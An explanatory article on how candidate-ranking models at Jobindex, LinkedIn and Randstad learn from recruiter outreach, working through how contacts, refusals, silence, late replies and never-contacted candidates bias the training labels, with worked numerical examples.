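# Feedback loops in candidate-ranking models trained on responses to recruiter outreach

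## How recruiter outreach becomes training data

Hiring platforms such as LinkedIn let recruiters search a database of people and message those who look suitable for a job. A ranking model scores each candidate for the job and sorts the search results by score. Engineers often train this model on records of whether the people recruiters messaged showed interest. These records cover only people whom a recruiter chose to message, so the model learns partly from recruiters' past choices. Its scores then influence whom recruiters see and message next, and the responses become training data for the next version of the model. This feedback loop makes it hard to tell how much a high score reflects a person's suitability and how much it reflects the habits of earlier recruiters.

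An *impression* is one candidate shown to one recruiter for one job or search. A *contact* occurs when a recruiter messages a candidate about a job or, at a staffing agency, puts the candidate forward to an employer. A *positive response* is a reply that expresses interest, and *silence* is the absence of a reply within the period the platform records. Engineers turn these events into *labels*, the numbers, usually 1 or 0, that the model has to predict for each candidate and job. *Retraining* means fitting the model again on newer records.

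Two platforms, Jobindex and LinkedIn, have published enough for an outsider to follow a job through the whole process. Jobindex is Denmark's largest job portal and also a recruitment agency, whose own recruiters search CVs on employers' behalf. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes its workflow, which Kaya knows from working there. LinkedIn Recruiter is the product recruiters use to search LinkedIn's members. *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* (Geyik, Guo and colleagues, 2018), written by LinkedIn employees, explains how it worked at the time. The paper is out of date because LinkedIn has since added an AI agent that does much of the searching itself, but it is still an unusually clear description of how outreach becomes training data.

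### From the database to the recruiter's screen

Suppose a Danish firm advertises for a bookkeeper and a Jobindex recruiter takes the job from the queue. The database holds over 180,000 CVs. The recruiter cannot reach some bookkeepers, either because they never registered or because they have taken their CV offline, which Jobindex allows. The records for this job will not include them.

The next step is retrieval, which cuts the database down to a set small enough to sort. When Jobindex recruiters search by hand, they use an ordinary keyword engine with free text, locations, job titles and filters such as education, salary expectations and contract type. The recruiter's choice of words therefore determines who comes up, and a search for "bookkeeper" may miss a bookkeeper who describes herself as an accounts assistant.

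LinkedIn's 2018 system found and ranked candidates in two stages. A search engine called Galene first retrieved matching profiles from hundreds of millions, using a query that the recruiter typed or that the software derived from a job advert or examples of ideal candidates. Ranking models then sorted the retrieved profiles in several passes, so a profile missed at the first stage was never scored at the second. Geyik and colleagues also observed that recruiters often could not say what they needed, since knowing which skills matter for a role can take deep knowledge of the field. According to the recruiting-software vendor Pin, LinkedIn's default is now a search in which the recruiter describes the role in plain English and the system picks the filters. If so, the system can now miss a candidate at retrieval because of how it interprets that description.

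The next step is ranking. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes the usual arrangement on large platforms as a series of rankers, each using more compute than the last to score a smaller pool of candidates. The early rankers make most of the exclusions, and the later, more careful ones never score the excluded candidates. Jobindex has a simpler set-up. Its model takes the text of a job advert and a CV and produces a matching score, and the 100 best-scoring candidates go on a list shown at the start of the recruiter's session. Jobindex chose the list's length by checking how many candidates recruiters normally looked at across 33,569 earlier jobs, so that a recruiter who used only the list would still look at about as many.

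Recruiters at Jobindex can ignore the model's list, and they did so for 21,695 (37%) of the 58,765 jobs that Kaya and Bogers analysed, going straight to their own searches. When they did use the list, they could still search by hand afterwards. Much of the outreach therefore goes to people the model did not recommend, which makes the feedback loop weaker than on a platform where every impression comes from the ranker. Recruiters decide whether to use the list job by job, often based on the industry and how difficult the job looks, so the model's records may contain many independent choices for some kinds of work and few for others.

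The averages that Kaya and Bogers report show how steeply the numbers fall for a single job:

| Stage at Jobindex | People per job | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| CV in the database | over 180,000 | Job seekers, who can register or go offline |
| On the recommended list | 100 | The ranking model |
| Viewed, on the list or in a manual search | 106 | The recruiter, from what the list and the searches bring up |
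| Opened for a closer look | 24 | The recruiter |
| Contacted | 23 | The recruiter, within a target |
| Positive response | about 3 | The candidate |

For any one job, more than 99.9% of the candidates in the database have no record of being viewed. Most of them are irrelevant, such as carpenters when the firm wants a bookkeeper. But some will be bookkeepers who didn't appear on the recruiter's screen because of their profile's wording or their score, and the job's records don't distinguish them from the carpenters.

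### From contact to reply

Jobindex tells its recruiters to contact between 15 and 25 relevant candidates per job, depending on factors such as the industry and the complexity of the position. Recruiters usually build a shortlist and message everyone on it at the end of the session. Because of the target, whether someone is contacted depends on more than their suitability. The thirtieth-best candidate may be capable but hear nothing when there are many good candidates, and a recruiter may message people with doubtful prospects to reach the target when there are few. Jobindex also asks recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, so a candidate who would be contacted in a quiet month could be passed over in a busy one.

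Recruiters may also choose whom to contact based on little information. Search results summarize each person's current role, education, work experience, skills, job preferences and, if the candidate gave it, location. Jobindex hides names, photographs, dates of birth and gender. Recruiters can shortlist from the summary alone, and they seem to do so. The median job has 21 contacts but only 16 opened CVs, which could not happen if recruiters always opened the full CV before messaging a candidate.

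A candidate who receives a message can tell Jobindex that they are interested in the job, tell it that they are not, or do nothing, as most do. Jobindex used this feedback to train its model. Geyik and colleagues explain that talent search on LinkedIn needs interest from both the recruiter and the candidate, whereas an ordinary search engine only needs to return results relevant to the person searching. LinkedIn's engineers therefore judged their models by measures such as the likelihood that a candidate would both receive an InMail, LinkedIn's form of recruiter message, and answer it positively. A candidate whom no recruiter messages cannot count as a success on this measure, however interested they might have been.

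Replies also take time. HR Brew's *LinkedIn's first agent Hiring Assistant expands availability globally after first year* (2025) quotes a recruiting leader at the consulting firm Jacobs, who said it sometimes takes six months to persuade someone to talk to a hiring manager. A platform that stops counting replies a few weeks after a message is sent would record such a person as not having replied.

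Neither platform could rely on knowing whether a candidate was eventually hired. Jobindex does not learn whether the employer hired any of the people its recruiters contacted. Its recruiters can see what share of their contacts responded positively, so that share serves as the working measure of success. At LinkedIn, Geyik and colleagues called the likelihood of a candidate receiving and accepting an offer an ideal measure, but one that might be unavailable or arrive late. A model trained on replies predicts who is likely to welcome a message. This is somewhat related to who would be hired and do the work well, but the platforms' own records cannot show how closely.

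### Logging and retraining

In LinkedIn's 2018 design, the system logged each set of search results, the *features* used to score the candidates, and what the recruiter did next. Features are the measured facts about the candidate, query and recruiter that the model takes as input. The system deliberately stored them at the time of the search because members edit their profiles. If engineers had recomputed the features months later, a junior accountant who had since become a finance director would have appeared in the training data as a finance director who received a message about a junior post.

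LinkedIn then periodically trained its ranking models on these logs. The training examples came from recruiters' actions on the results the system had displayed, and from candidates' replies. So if the previous model ranked a matching candidate too low for the recruiter to see, she contributed no example to the next model's training.

Even for the people the logs cover, the absence of an event is hard to interpret. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* notes that job seekers who do not apply for a job may never have seen it, may not have wanted it, may have thought their chances poor, or may have been unsuited to it. Similarly, a recruiter who did not message someone may have missed them, judged them wrong for the job, or guessed that they would not answer.

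The speed of the feedback loop depends on how often the platform retrains its model. Jobindex recruiters sent more than 1.3 million messages between April 2023 and July 2025, the period Kaya and Bogers studied, but the company never retrained its model in that time, so the loop did not operate. The model could still reflect older biases. Jobindex removed names and photographs from its search results in 2021, and Kaya and Bogers suspect that the model may have picked up biases from the years when recruiters could still see them. In 2018, LinkedIn retrained its models periodically, but its engineers also worked on methods that learned a recruiter's preferences within a single search session from immediate reactions to the candidates on screen, which can complete the loop in minutes.

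### LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant

Hiring Assistant, LinkedIn's first AI agent, uses large language models to carry out a series of tasks with limited supervision. Jacobs began piloting it in autumn 2024, and LinkedIn made it available globally in September 2025. ZenML's *Building an Enterprise-Grade AI Agent for Recruiting at Scale* (2025), which summarises LinkedIn's October 2025 engineering account, describes its specialised components. One draws up the qualifications for a role from the recruiter's request, the recruiter's past successful projects and other information. Another writes many search queries, runs them and revises them according to the results. A third compares candidates with the qualifications and gives the recruiter a recommendation with supporting evidence. A fourth writes and sends the messages.

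The steps are the same as in 2018, but software now makes more of the choices. Recruiters used to write a query and read down the results. Now the agent writes the queries and uses its assessments to guide the next round of searching, while the recruiter mainly approves the qualifications and decides who goes forward. According to LinkedIn data from January 2026, cited by Pin, recruiters review 81% fewer profiles for each qualified match. This saves time, but it probably also leaves fewer records of recruiters viewing candidates and rejecting them, since the agent has already set most of those people aside.

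The agent learns from recruiters differently than through the periodic retraining used in 2018. According to ZenML, a component tracks each recruiter's actions, such as adding a candidate to a pipeline or sending an InMail, and adjusts the recommendations accordingly. LinkedIn treats a recruiter's engagement with a candidate as a strong positive signal, and over time the agent recommends more people who fit the pattern. The recruiter's choice therefore counts as evidence by itself, before the candidate has replied. For customers who already used LinkedIn Recruiter, the agent can draw on their past activity from the first day.

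LinkedIn's agent changes the qualifications only after the recruiter approves the change. Its memory of a recruiter's preferences stays within that recruiter's environment, and LinkedIn does not use it to train language models. These limits on memory address privacy concerns more than concerns about feedback. When a stored preference changes the next list of candidates, it affects who gets seen much as retraining the model would, but for only one recruiter and without waiting for retraining.

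LinkedIn told Computer Weekly in early 2026 that it intends a recruiter's preferences, such as for a certain level of experience, to carry over into later searches. The company also said that the recruiter makes the final decision and that it tests its agents for gender and demographic bias before release. The recruiter's decision is a safeguard for candidates on the agent's list, but it doesn't help anyone the agent left out.

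At the end of September 2026, LinkedIn announced a successor, Hiring Assistant 2. Its press release presented the product as a response to a market in which hiring is down 30% on pre-pandemic levels, each applicant sends 30% more applications, and employers struggle to find candidates whose skills they can trust. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot*, described the main changes as better personalisation and matching. Pin lists a memory for hiring patterns and signals of how receptive a candidate is likely to be, and gives a release date of November 2026. Both additions directly affect the feedback loop, because the memory carries past selections forward and the signals favour people who look likely to reply.

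LinkedIn also says that recruiters are four times more likely to reach out to candidates whom the new tool surfaces. *LinkedIn Hiring Assistant 2 and the Rise of Recruiter-Side AI Agents* (2026), from the job-seekers' advice site Past the Bots, repeats the figure but does not say what the comparison is with. The tool may well be finding better candidates, but a tool that learns whom a recruiter usually messages and suggests similar people would also raise the rate of outreach, whether or not they are better suited to the job.

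### When the employer answers

The last steps are different at a staffing agency. A recruiter, often called a consultant, finds a candidate and puts them forward to a client, who then invites the candidate, declines or doesn't follow up. The client may have seen only the handful of people the consultant picked. Unlike a candidate's "yes, I'm interested", the client's response can provide a good deal of information about what the client wanted. But the data has the same gap as before, because nobody knows how the client would have responded to the people the consultant didn't put forward.

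Randstad, one of the world's largest staffing companies, had about 236,100 clients in 2020, and its systems recommend thousands of job seekers to them every day. In *conSultantBERT*, Lavi, Medentsiy and Graus (2021) used the company's records of placements and of consultants' dealings with job seekers to train a language model that matches résumés to vacancies. They planned to feed the model's output into the larger recommender system. Their dataset contained 274,407 résumé-vacancy pairs, of which 126,679 counted as good matches.

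The client's answer affects those labels less than one might expect. Lavi and colleagues counted a pair as positive if the consultant and the job seeker had any contact, from a phone call to a job offer. A call that led nowhere and a job offer therefore carry the same label, so the model can't be trained to distinguish the candidates the client liked from that label alone. Consultants also determined most of the negatives. In 109,724 pairs, a consultant had looked at a job seeker's profile and rejected it without getting in touch. The remaining 38,004 negative pairs matched a vacancy with a résumé drawn at random from the pool, on the assumption that a random person is probably a poor fit.

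Although the employer makes the final decision on each placement, Randstad's model learned mostly which job seekers its consultants had thought worth talking to. The model also had less information than the consultants. The average résumé was about 2,500 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which language models process text), and the model processed only the first 512. Anything later in a résumé that persuaded a consultant could affect the label without being part of the model's input.

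## What the model learns from contacts, refusals and silence

A platform that trains on candidates' replies learns more about the candidates than Randstad did, but a recruiter's choice still goes into every label. For a candidate with recorded features x whom the platform has shown to a recruiter,

P(positive response | shown, x) = P(contact | shown, x) × P(positive response | contact, x)

where the vertical bar means "given". The probability of contact, or *contact propensity*, depends on the recruiter. The probability of a positive response after contact depends mainly on the candidate. The equation involves no assumptions, since a positive response requires a contact. But engineers have to choose which of these quantities their model will estimate, and they make that choice when they decide what to do with candidates whom a recruiter saw and didn't contact.

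### Labelling the people nobody contacted

*Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (Ramanath, Inan and colleagues, 2018) describes a set of neural-network rankers for LinkedIn Recruiter. Each training example was a candidate shown to a recruiter, labeled 1 if the candidate accepted an InMail and 0 otherwise, so a candidate the recruiter scrolled past gets the same 0 as one who read the message and turned it down. This can be called the all-impressions label.

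In one version that LinkedIn trained, the network gave each candidate a score σ between 0 and 1, and training minimized the cross-entropy penalty, −[y log σ + (1 − y) log(1 − σ)], where y is the label. If a share m of many similar candidates have the label 1, their average penalty is −[m log σ + (1 − m) log(1 − σ)], which is lowest when σ equals m. The model therefore learns the share of shown candidates who were both contacted and interested, which is the whole product in the equation above.

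Engineers can instead use a contacts-only label, discarding everyone the recruiter didn't contact. The share of 1s is then the share of contacted candidates who responded positively, so the probability of being contacted is no longer a factor in it.

Suppose a platform shows recruiters 1,000 candidates from group A and 1,000 from group B. The groups can be any two that the model's features distinguish, such as candidates who call themselves bookkeepers and candidates who call themselves accounts assistants. In both groups, 30% would respond positively if contacted, but recruiters contact 20% of group A and only 10% of group B.

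| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Contacts | 200 | 100 |
| Positive responses | 60 | 30 |
| Estimate from the all-impressions label | 6% | 3% |
| Estimate from the contacts-only label | 30% | 30% |

With the all-impressions label, the model scores group A twice as high as group B, though the groups are equally interested. The penalty applies to everyone in group B, including unusually keen people. An accounts assistant with a 50% chance of responding positively if contacted gets a score of 5%, which ranks her below an average bookkeeper at 6%.

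Ramanath and colleagues also trained the network on pairs of candidates from the same search session, one who had accepted an InMail and one who had not, to widen the gap between their scores. Comparing people within a session removes some of the recruiter's influence, because the number of people the recruiter messages no longer matters much. But the recruiter's preferences among those people remain, since a candidate the recruiter skipped can still be the one the network learns to score lower.

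LinkedIn's measure of success, the fraction of top-ranked candidates who received and accepted an InMail, depended on the same two choices. In a three-week live test in 2017, a model built from many small decision trees raised this fraction by 7.5% among the top five candidates, compared with a simpler logistic regression. The gain could have come from ranking people higher who were more willing to talk, or who looked more like those recruiters usually message.

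The contacts-only label discards 1,700 of the 2,000 impressions in the example, so the estimate for group B rests on 100 people. Its standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for group A. If recruiters had contacted only 10 people from group B, the standard error would be more than 14 points. The 100 people contacted may also differ from the other 900 in hidden information, meaning something that influenced the recruiter and predicts the reply but is missing from the data.

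Recruiters almost never contact certain people for a given kind of job. The training data for a contacts-only model for bookkeeping jobs probably included no carpenters, so the model's score for a carpenter is an extrapolation. He might get a high score because he can start immediately, if that went with positive replies among bookkeepers. LinkedIn's 2018 ranker was partly protected from this problem because the search criteria removed most such people before it scored anyone. Jobindex's model has a harder task because it recommends 100 people from a database that covers every occupation.

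One remedy is to add random people from the database and label them 0, as Lavi and colleagues did at Randstad. This teaches the model that carpenters rarely suit bookkeeping jobs, but it also makes the model's estimates depend on contact propensity again. Suppose engineers keep the 300 contacted candidates from the example and add 1,000 random people from each group. Group A then has 60 positive labels among 1,200 people, or 5%, and group B has 30 among 1,100, or 2.7%. If they add only 100 from each group, the estimates are 20% and 15%. The more random people they add, the closer the ratio between the groups gets to the two-to-one of the all-impressions label. An engineer who adds random people only to keep carpenters off the list may not realize that the number added also determines how much recruiters' past habits affect the estimates.

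### Contact as evidence of fit

The contact propensity, treated so far as contamination, also carries information about fit, because recruiters usually have reasons for choosing whom to contact, and many of those reasons are about the job. Ramanath and colleagues aimed to rank candidates by the likelihood that they would be a good fit and also be willing to accept the InMail. A reply is mostly evidence of willingness. Most of the evidence of fit in LinkedIn's logs comes from the recruiter's decision to write. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* similarly distinguishes qualification (evidence that someone meets the job's criteria) from preference (either side's willingness).

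The counts in the table would be the same if 20% of the people shown from group A and only 10% of those from group B were qualified for the job, and recruiters contacted exactly those people. The 6% and 3% would then be the shares of people who are both qualified and willing, which is what an employer would want to know. The counts therefore can't show whether recruiters overlooked half the good candidates in group B or correctly found half as many there as in group A.

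If the second reading is right, removing the contact propensity can make the ranking much worse. Suppose recruiters see 1,000 bookkeepers for a bookkeeping job, contact 200 and get 30 positive replies, a rate of 15%. They also see 1,000 shop managers who are looking for work, but contact only 10, who used to do their shops' accounts. Six of them reply positively, a rate of 60%. Unless the model can tell from the CVs what set those 10 apart, the contacts-only label will lead it to score shop managers in general four times as high as bookkeepers. The recruiter will then get a list of people who are interested in the job but can't do it. The all-impressions label gives 3% for the bookkeepers and 0.6% for the shop managers, which is a much better order.

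Some indirect evidence suggests that employers choose well when deciding whom to approach. In *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations*, Horton (2017) ran an experiment in an online labour market where an algorithm recommended workers to employers. Employers with technical vacancies who received recommendations had a 20% higher fill rate than those who did not. The additional workers they recruited were considerably stronger than average and statistically indistinguishable from those employers recruited on their own. Employers' own choices therefore seem to favour stronger workers too, although this doesn't show that the workers they passed over were weak.

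In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) worked with the French public employment service on the reverse task of recommending vacancies to job seekers. Their model gives each vacancy a utility, meaning how much the job seeker would value the job, and a probability p that an application succeeds. The best ranking orders vacancies by p times the job seeker's expected gain from a successful application, taking into account that they will apply only if it seems worthwhile. In the first of two randomized field experiments, job seekers responded better to recommendations that combined information about preferences and hiring prospects than to those based on only one. In the second, new algorithms that also used application behaviour did much better than the original ones, particularly in clicks and applications.

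Ranking vacancies by predicted applications alone came close to the best ranking in that study. This seems to favour training on what candidates do, though how strongly depends on what the action costs them. In Bied and colleagues' calculation, the lowest utility at which an application is worthwhile includes the term (cost of applying + cost of rejection) / p, where p is the chance of success. A job seeker with a poor chance needs a much better job to make applying worthwhile, so an application is also evidence that the job seeker thinks they have a reasonable chance. If both costs are zero, the term vanishes and the decision no longer depends on p.

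*Effectiveness of job title based embeddings on résumé to job ad recommendation* (Kaya and Bogers, 2021) describes how Jobindex recruiters send candidates a message with a link that makes responding easy. Candidates can express interest without writing an application, so they have little reason to consider carefully whether the employer would want them. A positive response is therefore probably weaker evidence of fit than an application, which makes it riskier to ignore the recruiter's judgement.

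Still, contact is a poor measure of fit on its own. At Jobindex it depends partly on the contact target and on how busy the recruiters are. Recruiters who can see their share of positive responses also have a reason to message people who seem likely to reply. The contact propensity then includes a guess about willingness, and multiplying it by the response rate counts willingness twice. A well-qualified bookkeeper who seems settled in her job gets a lower score on both.

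A platform can also estimate the recruiter's choice and the candidate's response separately, then decide how much weight to give each. Joint models are based on this idea, including the one Rus, Mansoury and colleagues (2026) propose in *Joint Modeling of Candidate and Recruiter Preferences for Fair Two-Sided Job Matching*.

### Refusals and silence

Most labels are uncertain even for the people a recruiter contacted. Jobindex recruiters contacted candidates 1,348,916 times over the 58,765 jobs that Kaya and Bogers analysed in 2026. Of these contacts, 14.86% drew a positive response and 13.67% drew a negative one. The other 71.47%, about 964,000 contacts, drew no response, so Jobindex learned very little about whether those candidates were interested.

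If engineers code silence as refusal, the estimated rate of interest is 14.9%. If they train only on replies, it is 52% (14.86 / (14.86 + 13.67)). The higher figure is correct only if silent candidates would have said yes as often as those who replied, which seems unlikely, because someone who wants the job has more reason to answer.

Counting silence as a 0 is correct if the platform wants to predict positive replies. It's a mistake if the platform wants to predict interest, because some silent candidates were interested but missed the message or forgot about it. How the model treats silence would matter less if silence were equally common among all kinds of candidates, because the choice would then mostly change the size of the scores and not their order. In the table below, the first row uses Jobindex's figures, and the other rows use invented figures to show what happens when the rate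 of silence varies.

| Candidates contacted | Positive | Negative | Silent | Estimate with silence as refusal | Estimate with silence dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobindex, 2023 to 2025 | 14.86% | 13.67% | 71.47% | 15% | 52% |
| People who check messages daily | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| People who rarely check messages | 10% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 50% |
| People who decline by replying | 15% | 45% | 40% | 15% | 25% |
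| People who decline by ignoring the message | 15% | 5% | 80% | 15% | 75% |

Coding silence as refusal penalizes people who rarely check their messages, even if they are as interested as people who check often. Leaving unanswered messages out of the training data fixes that but penalizes people who reply to decline. They score a third as high as people who ignore messages they don't want, although a recruiter who contacts 100 people of either kind will hear from 15 who are interested.

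This second problem seems to occur in Jobindex's own data. In the dataset that Kaya and Bogers used in 2021, recruiters contacted an average of 18.4 people per job, of whom 2.4 responded positively, 5.1 responded negatively and 10.9 did not respond. Between that dataset and the later one, the share saying yes barely changed, from 13% to 15%, while the share saying no fell from 28% to 14% and silence rose from 59% to 71%. Coding silence as refusal therefore gives similar positive rates for both datasets. Dropping silence gives 32% for the first and 52% for the second, which would lead an engineer to conclude wrongly that candidates had become far more interested in what recruiters offered them. The two datasets cover different periods and jobs, so it is unclear why refusals became rarer, but the simplest explanation is that more people had stopped bothering to decline.

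A third option is to model silence as a separate outcome. The probability of a positive response after contact is the probability of any reply multiplied by the probability that a reply is positive. At Jobindex, this is 28.53% × 52.09% = 14.86%. A model that estimates the two parts separately can distinguish someone who seldom replies from someone who often replies but usually says no. The recruiter might then phone the first person and leave the second alone.

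Modelling silence in this way doesn't show how many silent people were interested. If a share q of them were, the true rate of interest at Jobindex was 14.86% + q × 71.47%. That is 22% if q is 10%, and 33% if q is 25%. The replies alone are consistent with any rate from 15% to 86%. A platform could narrow this range by phoning a random sample of the people who didn't reply.

Refusals are also hard to interpret because candidates refuse for different reasons. Kaya and Bogers listed three in 2021: the candidate might not want the job, might not want to work for that company, or might already have found a job elsewhere. Someone who has just started as a bookkeeper at another firm may be an excellent match for a bookkeeping job, but labelling her refusal 0 would teach the model that people like her are not. The first two reasons also have different implications for future jobs, since a person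 who dislikes one employer may welcome the same work at another.

For this reason, Kaya and Bogers left negative responses out of their 2021 experiments, which compared ways of representing CVs and job adverts as numbers. They used only positive responses, and only for jobs that had at least five of them. This left 303,758 responses for 45,173 of the 426,226 job postings in the data. However, the experiments tested whether a method ranked known positive candidates near the top of its list, so ranking anyone else there still counted against the method, whether that person had refused, stayed silent or never received a message.

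Jobindex's deployed model is a different system. Jobindex trained it on candidates' feedback, so refusals were probably the negative examples and silence was probably left out, but Kaya and Bogers (2026) don't specify how either was labeled. They also don't say whether Jobindex added random or uncontacted people as negatives. Without these details, we can't tell whether the model's scores estimate something closer to 15% or 52% for an average contacted candidate, or how much they reflect a candidate's propensity to be contacted.

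Some platforms might prefer to grade responses on a scale instead of labeling them 0 or 1, with different grades for silence and refusal. Which of the two is graded lower matters here too. In a thesis on job recommendation, Walterbos (2019) tested ways of grading feedback for NDCG, a common measure that is higher when a ranking puts the most relevant items near the top. When missing feedback was penalized more than negative feedback, NDCG could no longer be used to tell the performance of different algorithms apart.

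### Late replies

Some silent candidates will reply later. In its 2017 live test, LinkedIn counted an acceptance only if it arrived within three days of the InMail, so someone who received a message on Monday and accepted it on Friday counted as a failure. Statisticians call such a record *right-censored*, meaning that observation stopped while the event could still happen.

Ramanath and colleagues mention the three-day window only for the test, not for the training labels, so LinkedIn may have waited longer when it trained its models. A short window does less harm in a test, where the same deadline applies to both models, unless one tends to return more people who reply slowly. In training, a short window would systematically lower the scores of those people.

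Suppose that 30% of the people in each of two groups will eventually accept, after an average of two days in one group and six in the other, and that the delays follow an exponential distribution. The chance that a pending acceptance arrives tomorrow then doesn't depend on how long the recruiter has waited. Within three days, 78% of the acceptances in the faster group will have arrived, but only 39% of those in the slower one. The labels will therefore show acceptance rates of 23% and 12% for two groups that are equally interested. People in demanding jobs who read their LinkedIn messages at the weekend could easily be in the slower group.

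A longer window would reduce the error, but engineers would have to wait longer for final labels: a month if the window is 30 days. If they instead use whatever replies have arrived by the day they retrain, the people contacted most recently will have had the least time to respond positively. If recruiters have only just started writing to people about a new type of job, the model may then learn that it attracts little interest.

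Online advertisers have the same problem, because a person may click on an advert today and buy the product two weeks later. Olivier Chapelle's delayed-feedback model, published in 2014 for display advertising, deals with it by estimating two things together. Translated to outreach, p(x) is the probability that a contacted candidate with features x will ever respond positively, and λ(x) is the speed at which such candidates respond, so that their average delay is 1/λ(x). Each contact adds one of two terms to the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the observed data:

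- for a candidate who responded positively after a delay d, p(x) × λ(x) × exp(−λ(x)d)
- for a candidate who has not responded positively after a time t, 1 − p(x) + p(x) × exp(−λ(x)t)

The term for a positive response is the probability p(x) that the candidate will ever respond positively, multiplied by the probability density of that delay. The term for no response is the probability 1 − p(x) that the candidate will never respond positively, plus the probability that they will but need longer than t. Training finds the functions p and λ that maximize the product of these terms over all contacts. Recruiters' search results would then be ranked by p(x), which no longer depends on how recently the training data was collected.

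In effect, the model weights each silence by its age. In the slower group, 30% of candidates eventually accept, with an average delay of six days. If a candidate in this group hasn't responded after three days, the probability that they will still accept is 0.3 × exp(−0.5) divided by 0.7 + 0.3 × exp(−0.5), or about 21%. After 30 days, it is 0.3%. A month's silence is therefore nearly as strong evidence against a candidate as a refusal, while a three-day silence is weak evidence.

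The method needs some changes for recruiting because candidates can decline, which ends the waiting, whereas advertisers rarely hear from people who have decided not to buy. A fuller model would have separate probabilities and speeds for acceptance and refusal, and treat silent candidates as a mixture of those who will accept later, those who will refuse later and those who will never answer. Recruiters also send reminders, probably more often to the candidates they like best, so the delay also partly reflects the recruiter's behaviour.

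The exponential distribution may also fit the delays badly. In a model with an average delay of six days, a six-month delay like the one the recruiting leader at Jacobs mentioned would be almost impossible. Engineers also need to follow some contacts for a long time. If they stop watching every contact after three days, a group in which many people accept slowly looks much like one in which few people accept, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of delays.

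The effect of late replies depends on the age of the data. Kaya and Bogers's records cover 27 months, so if recruiters sent messages at a steady rate, only about 4% were sent in the final month. Even if some replies took a month, delay could explain very little of the 71% of messages that went unanswered at Jobindex. It would matter much more on a platform that retrained every night, because most of the newest messages would not yet have been answered.

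## Candidates who were never contacted

Unlike a late reply, a reply from someone no recruiter messaged will never arrive. In the example of two groups of 1,000 people, recruiters contacted 200 from group A and 100 from group B, so the platform has no responses from the other 1,700. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which the data contain outcomes only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected. Courts and lenders also have this problem. A judge finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the defendant is released, and a bank finds out whether an applicant will repay only if it grants the loan. Much of the research concerns those two settings, so some of the best evidence comes from outside recruiting.

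Let x be a candidate's recorded features and u the hidden information about them. Let C be 1 if the recruiter contacts the candidate and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the candidate would respond positively to a contact and 0 if they wouldn't. Everyone has a value of Y, but the platform learns it only when C is 1. For candidates shown to a recruiter,

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(C = 1 | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, C = 1) + P(C = 0 | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, C = 0)

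The left-hand side is the response rate the platform would get by contacting everyone with features x. The platform's records contain every quantity on the right except the last, the rate at which people who were not contacted would have responded. For group B, the sum is 10% × 30% + 90% × the unknown rate, which is 3% if none of the 900 uncontacted people would have responded positively and 93% if all of them would have.

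To estimate interest, engineers have to assume a rate for the candidates who were never contacted. The all-impressions label sets that rate to zero, which gives an overall estimate of 3%. The contacts-only label sets it equal to the rate among contacted candidates, which gives 30%. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends marking the uncontacted candidates' outcomes as missing instead of coding them as 0. This avoids assuming that none of them were interested, but their rate of interest is still unknown.

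### What a model can learn from recruiters' choices

The 30% is correct if contact depends only on recorded features. Contacted and uncontacted people with the same features would then respond at the same rate, so P(Y = 1 | x, C = 1) equals P(Y = 1 | x). Statisticians call such outcomes *missing at random*, which is a confusing name because recruiters may choose very systematically. It means only that once we know x, knowing whom the recruiter contacted doesn't help predict Y. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that decides every application by the same scoring model and uses no outside information.

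Suppose half the people in each group are ready to change jobs and say so in a field on their profiles. Of these, 40% would respond positively if contacted, compared with 20% of the others, so the average rate is 30%. Group B has 1,000 people, and recruiters contact 15% of those who are ready and 5% of the others, which makes 75 and 25 people. They get 30 positive responses from the ready people and 5 from the others, or 35 out of 100. The positive response rate among contacted people in group B is therefore 5 percentage points higher than the rate for the whole group. But a model that takes readiness as an input learns the correct rates of 40% and 20%, and averaging its scores over everyone in group B gives 30%.

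A recruiter's unrecorded reason for skipping a candidate counts as hidden information only if it is related to how that candidate would have replied. If a recruiter skips someone because it's a busy week, the reason probably has little to do with how that person would have replied.

Jobindex recruiters often seem to shortlist people from the summary on the screen, which makes it more plausible that recorded features explain their choices. But the model must also receive those features, and Randstad's model never received the later part of a long résumé. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that information can become hidden later, when a lender loses the right to use a feature that influenced its past decisions. Removing photographs could have had the same effect at Jobindex, because a model without them can't account for a choice that a photograph influenced.

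When contact also depends on hidden information, the contacts-only estimate can be wrong no matter how much data the platform collects. If people mention their readiness only in a part of the CV that the model doesn't process, everyone in group B gets a score of 35%. With 10,000 contacts instead of 100, the score would still be about 35%, but its smaller standard error would make it look more trustworthy.

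*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what can be learned about an algorithm's fairness and accuracy when the decision-maker had information that is missing from the data. In general, the data then determine only a range of possible values. To get exact values, the paper assumes that outcomes are missing at random and that everyone had some chance of selection. Methods that use, for example, differences between decision-makers can narrow the range, but they need further assumptions.

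Platforms can't tell from their records alone whether recruiters had important information that the model lacks. A direct check would compare the responses of contacted and uncontacted people with the same features, but the platform has no responses from uncontacted people. Adding features to the model makes it less likely that the model is missing something important the recruiters knew.

For candidates who had no chance of being contacted, even a complete record of what recruiters knew isn't enough to estimate how they would have responded. *Overlap* is the condition that P(C = 1 | x) is greater than zero for every kind of candidate the model will score. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (Jia, Hanasusanto and colleagues, 2023) requires overlap at every stage of selection, because without it the data contain no information about some people's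 outcomes. If recruiters never contact bookkeepers who have been out of work for five years, the records will be identical whether 5% or 60% of them would have responded positively. The model will still score these bookkeepers, based on how other people responded.

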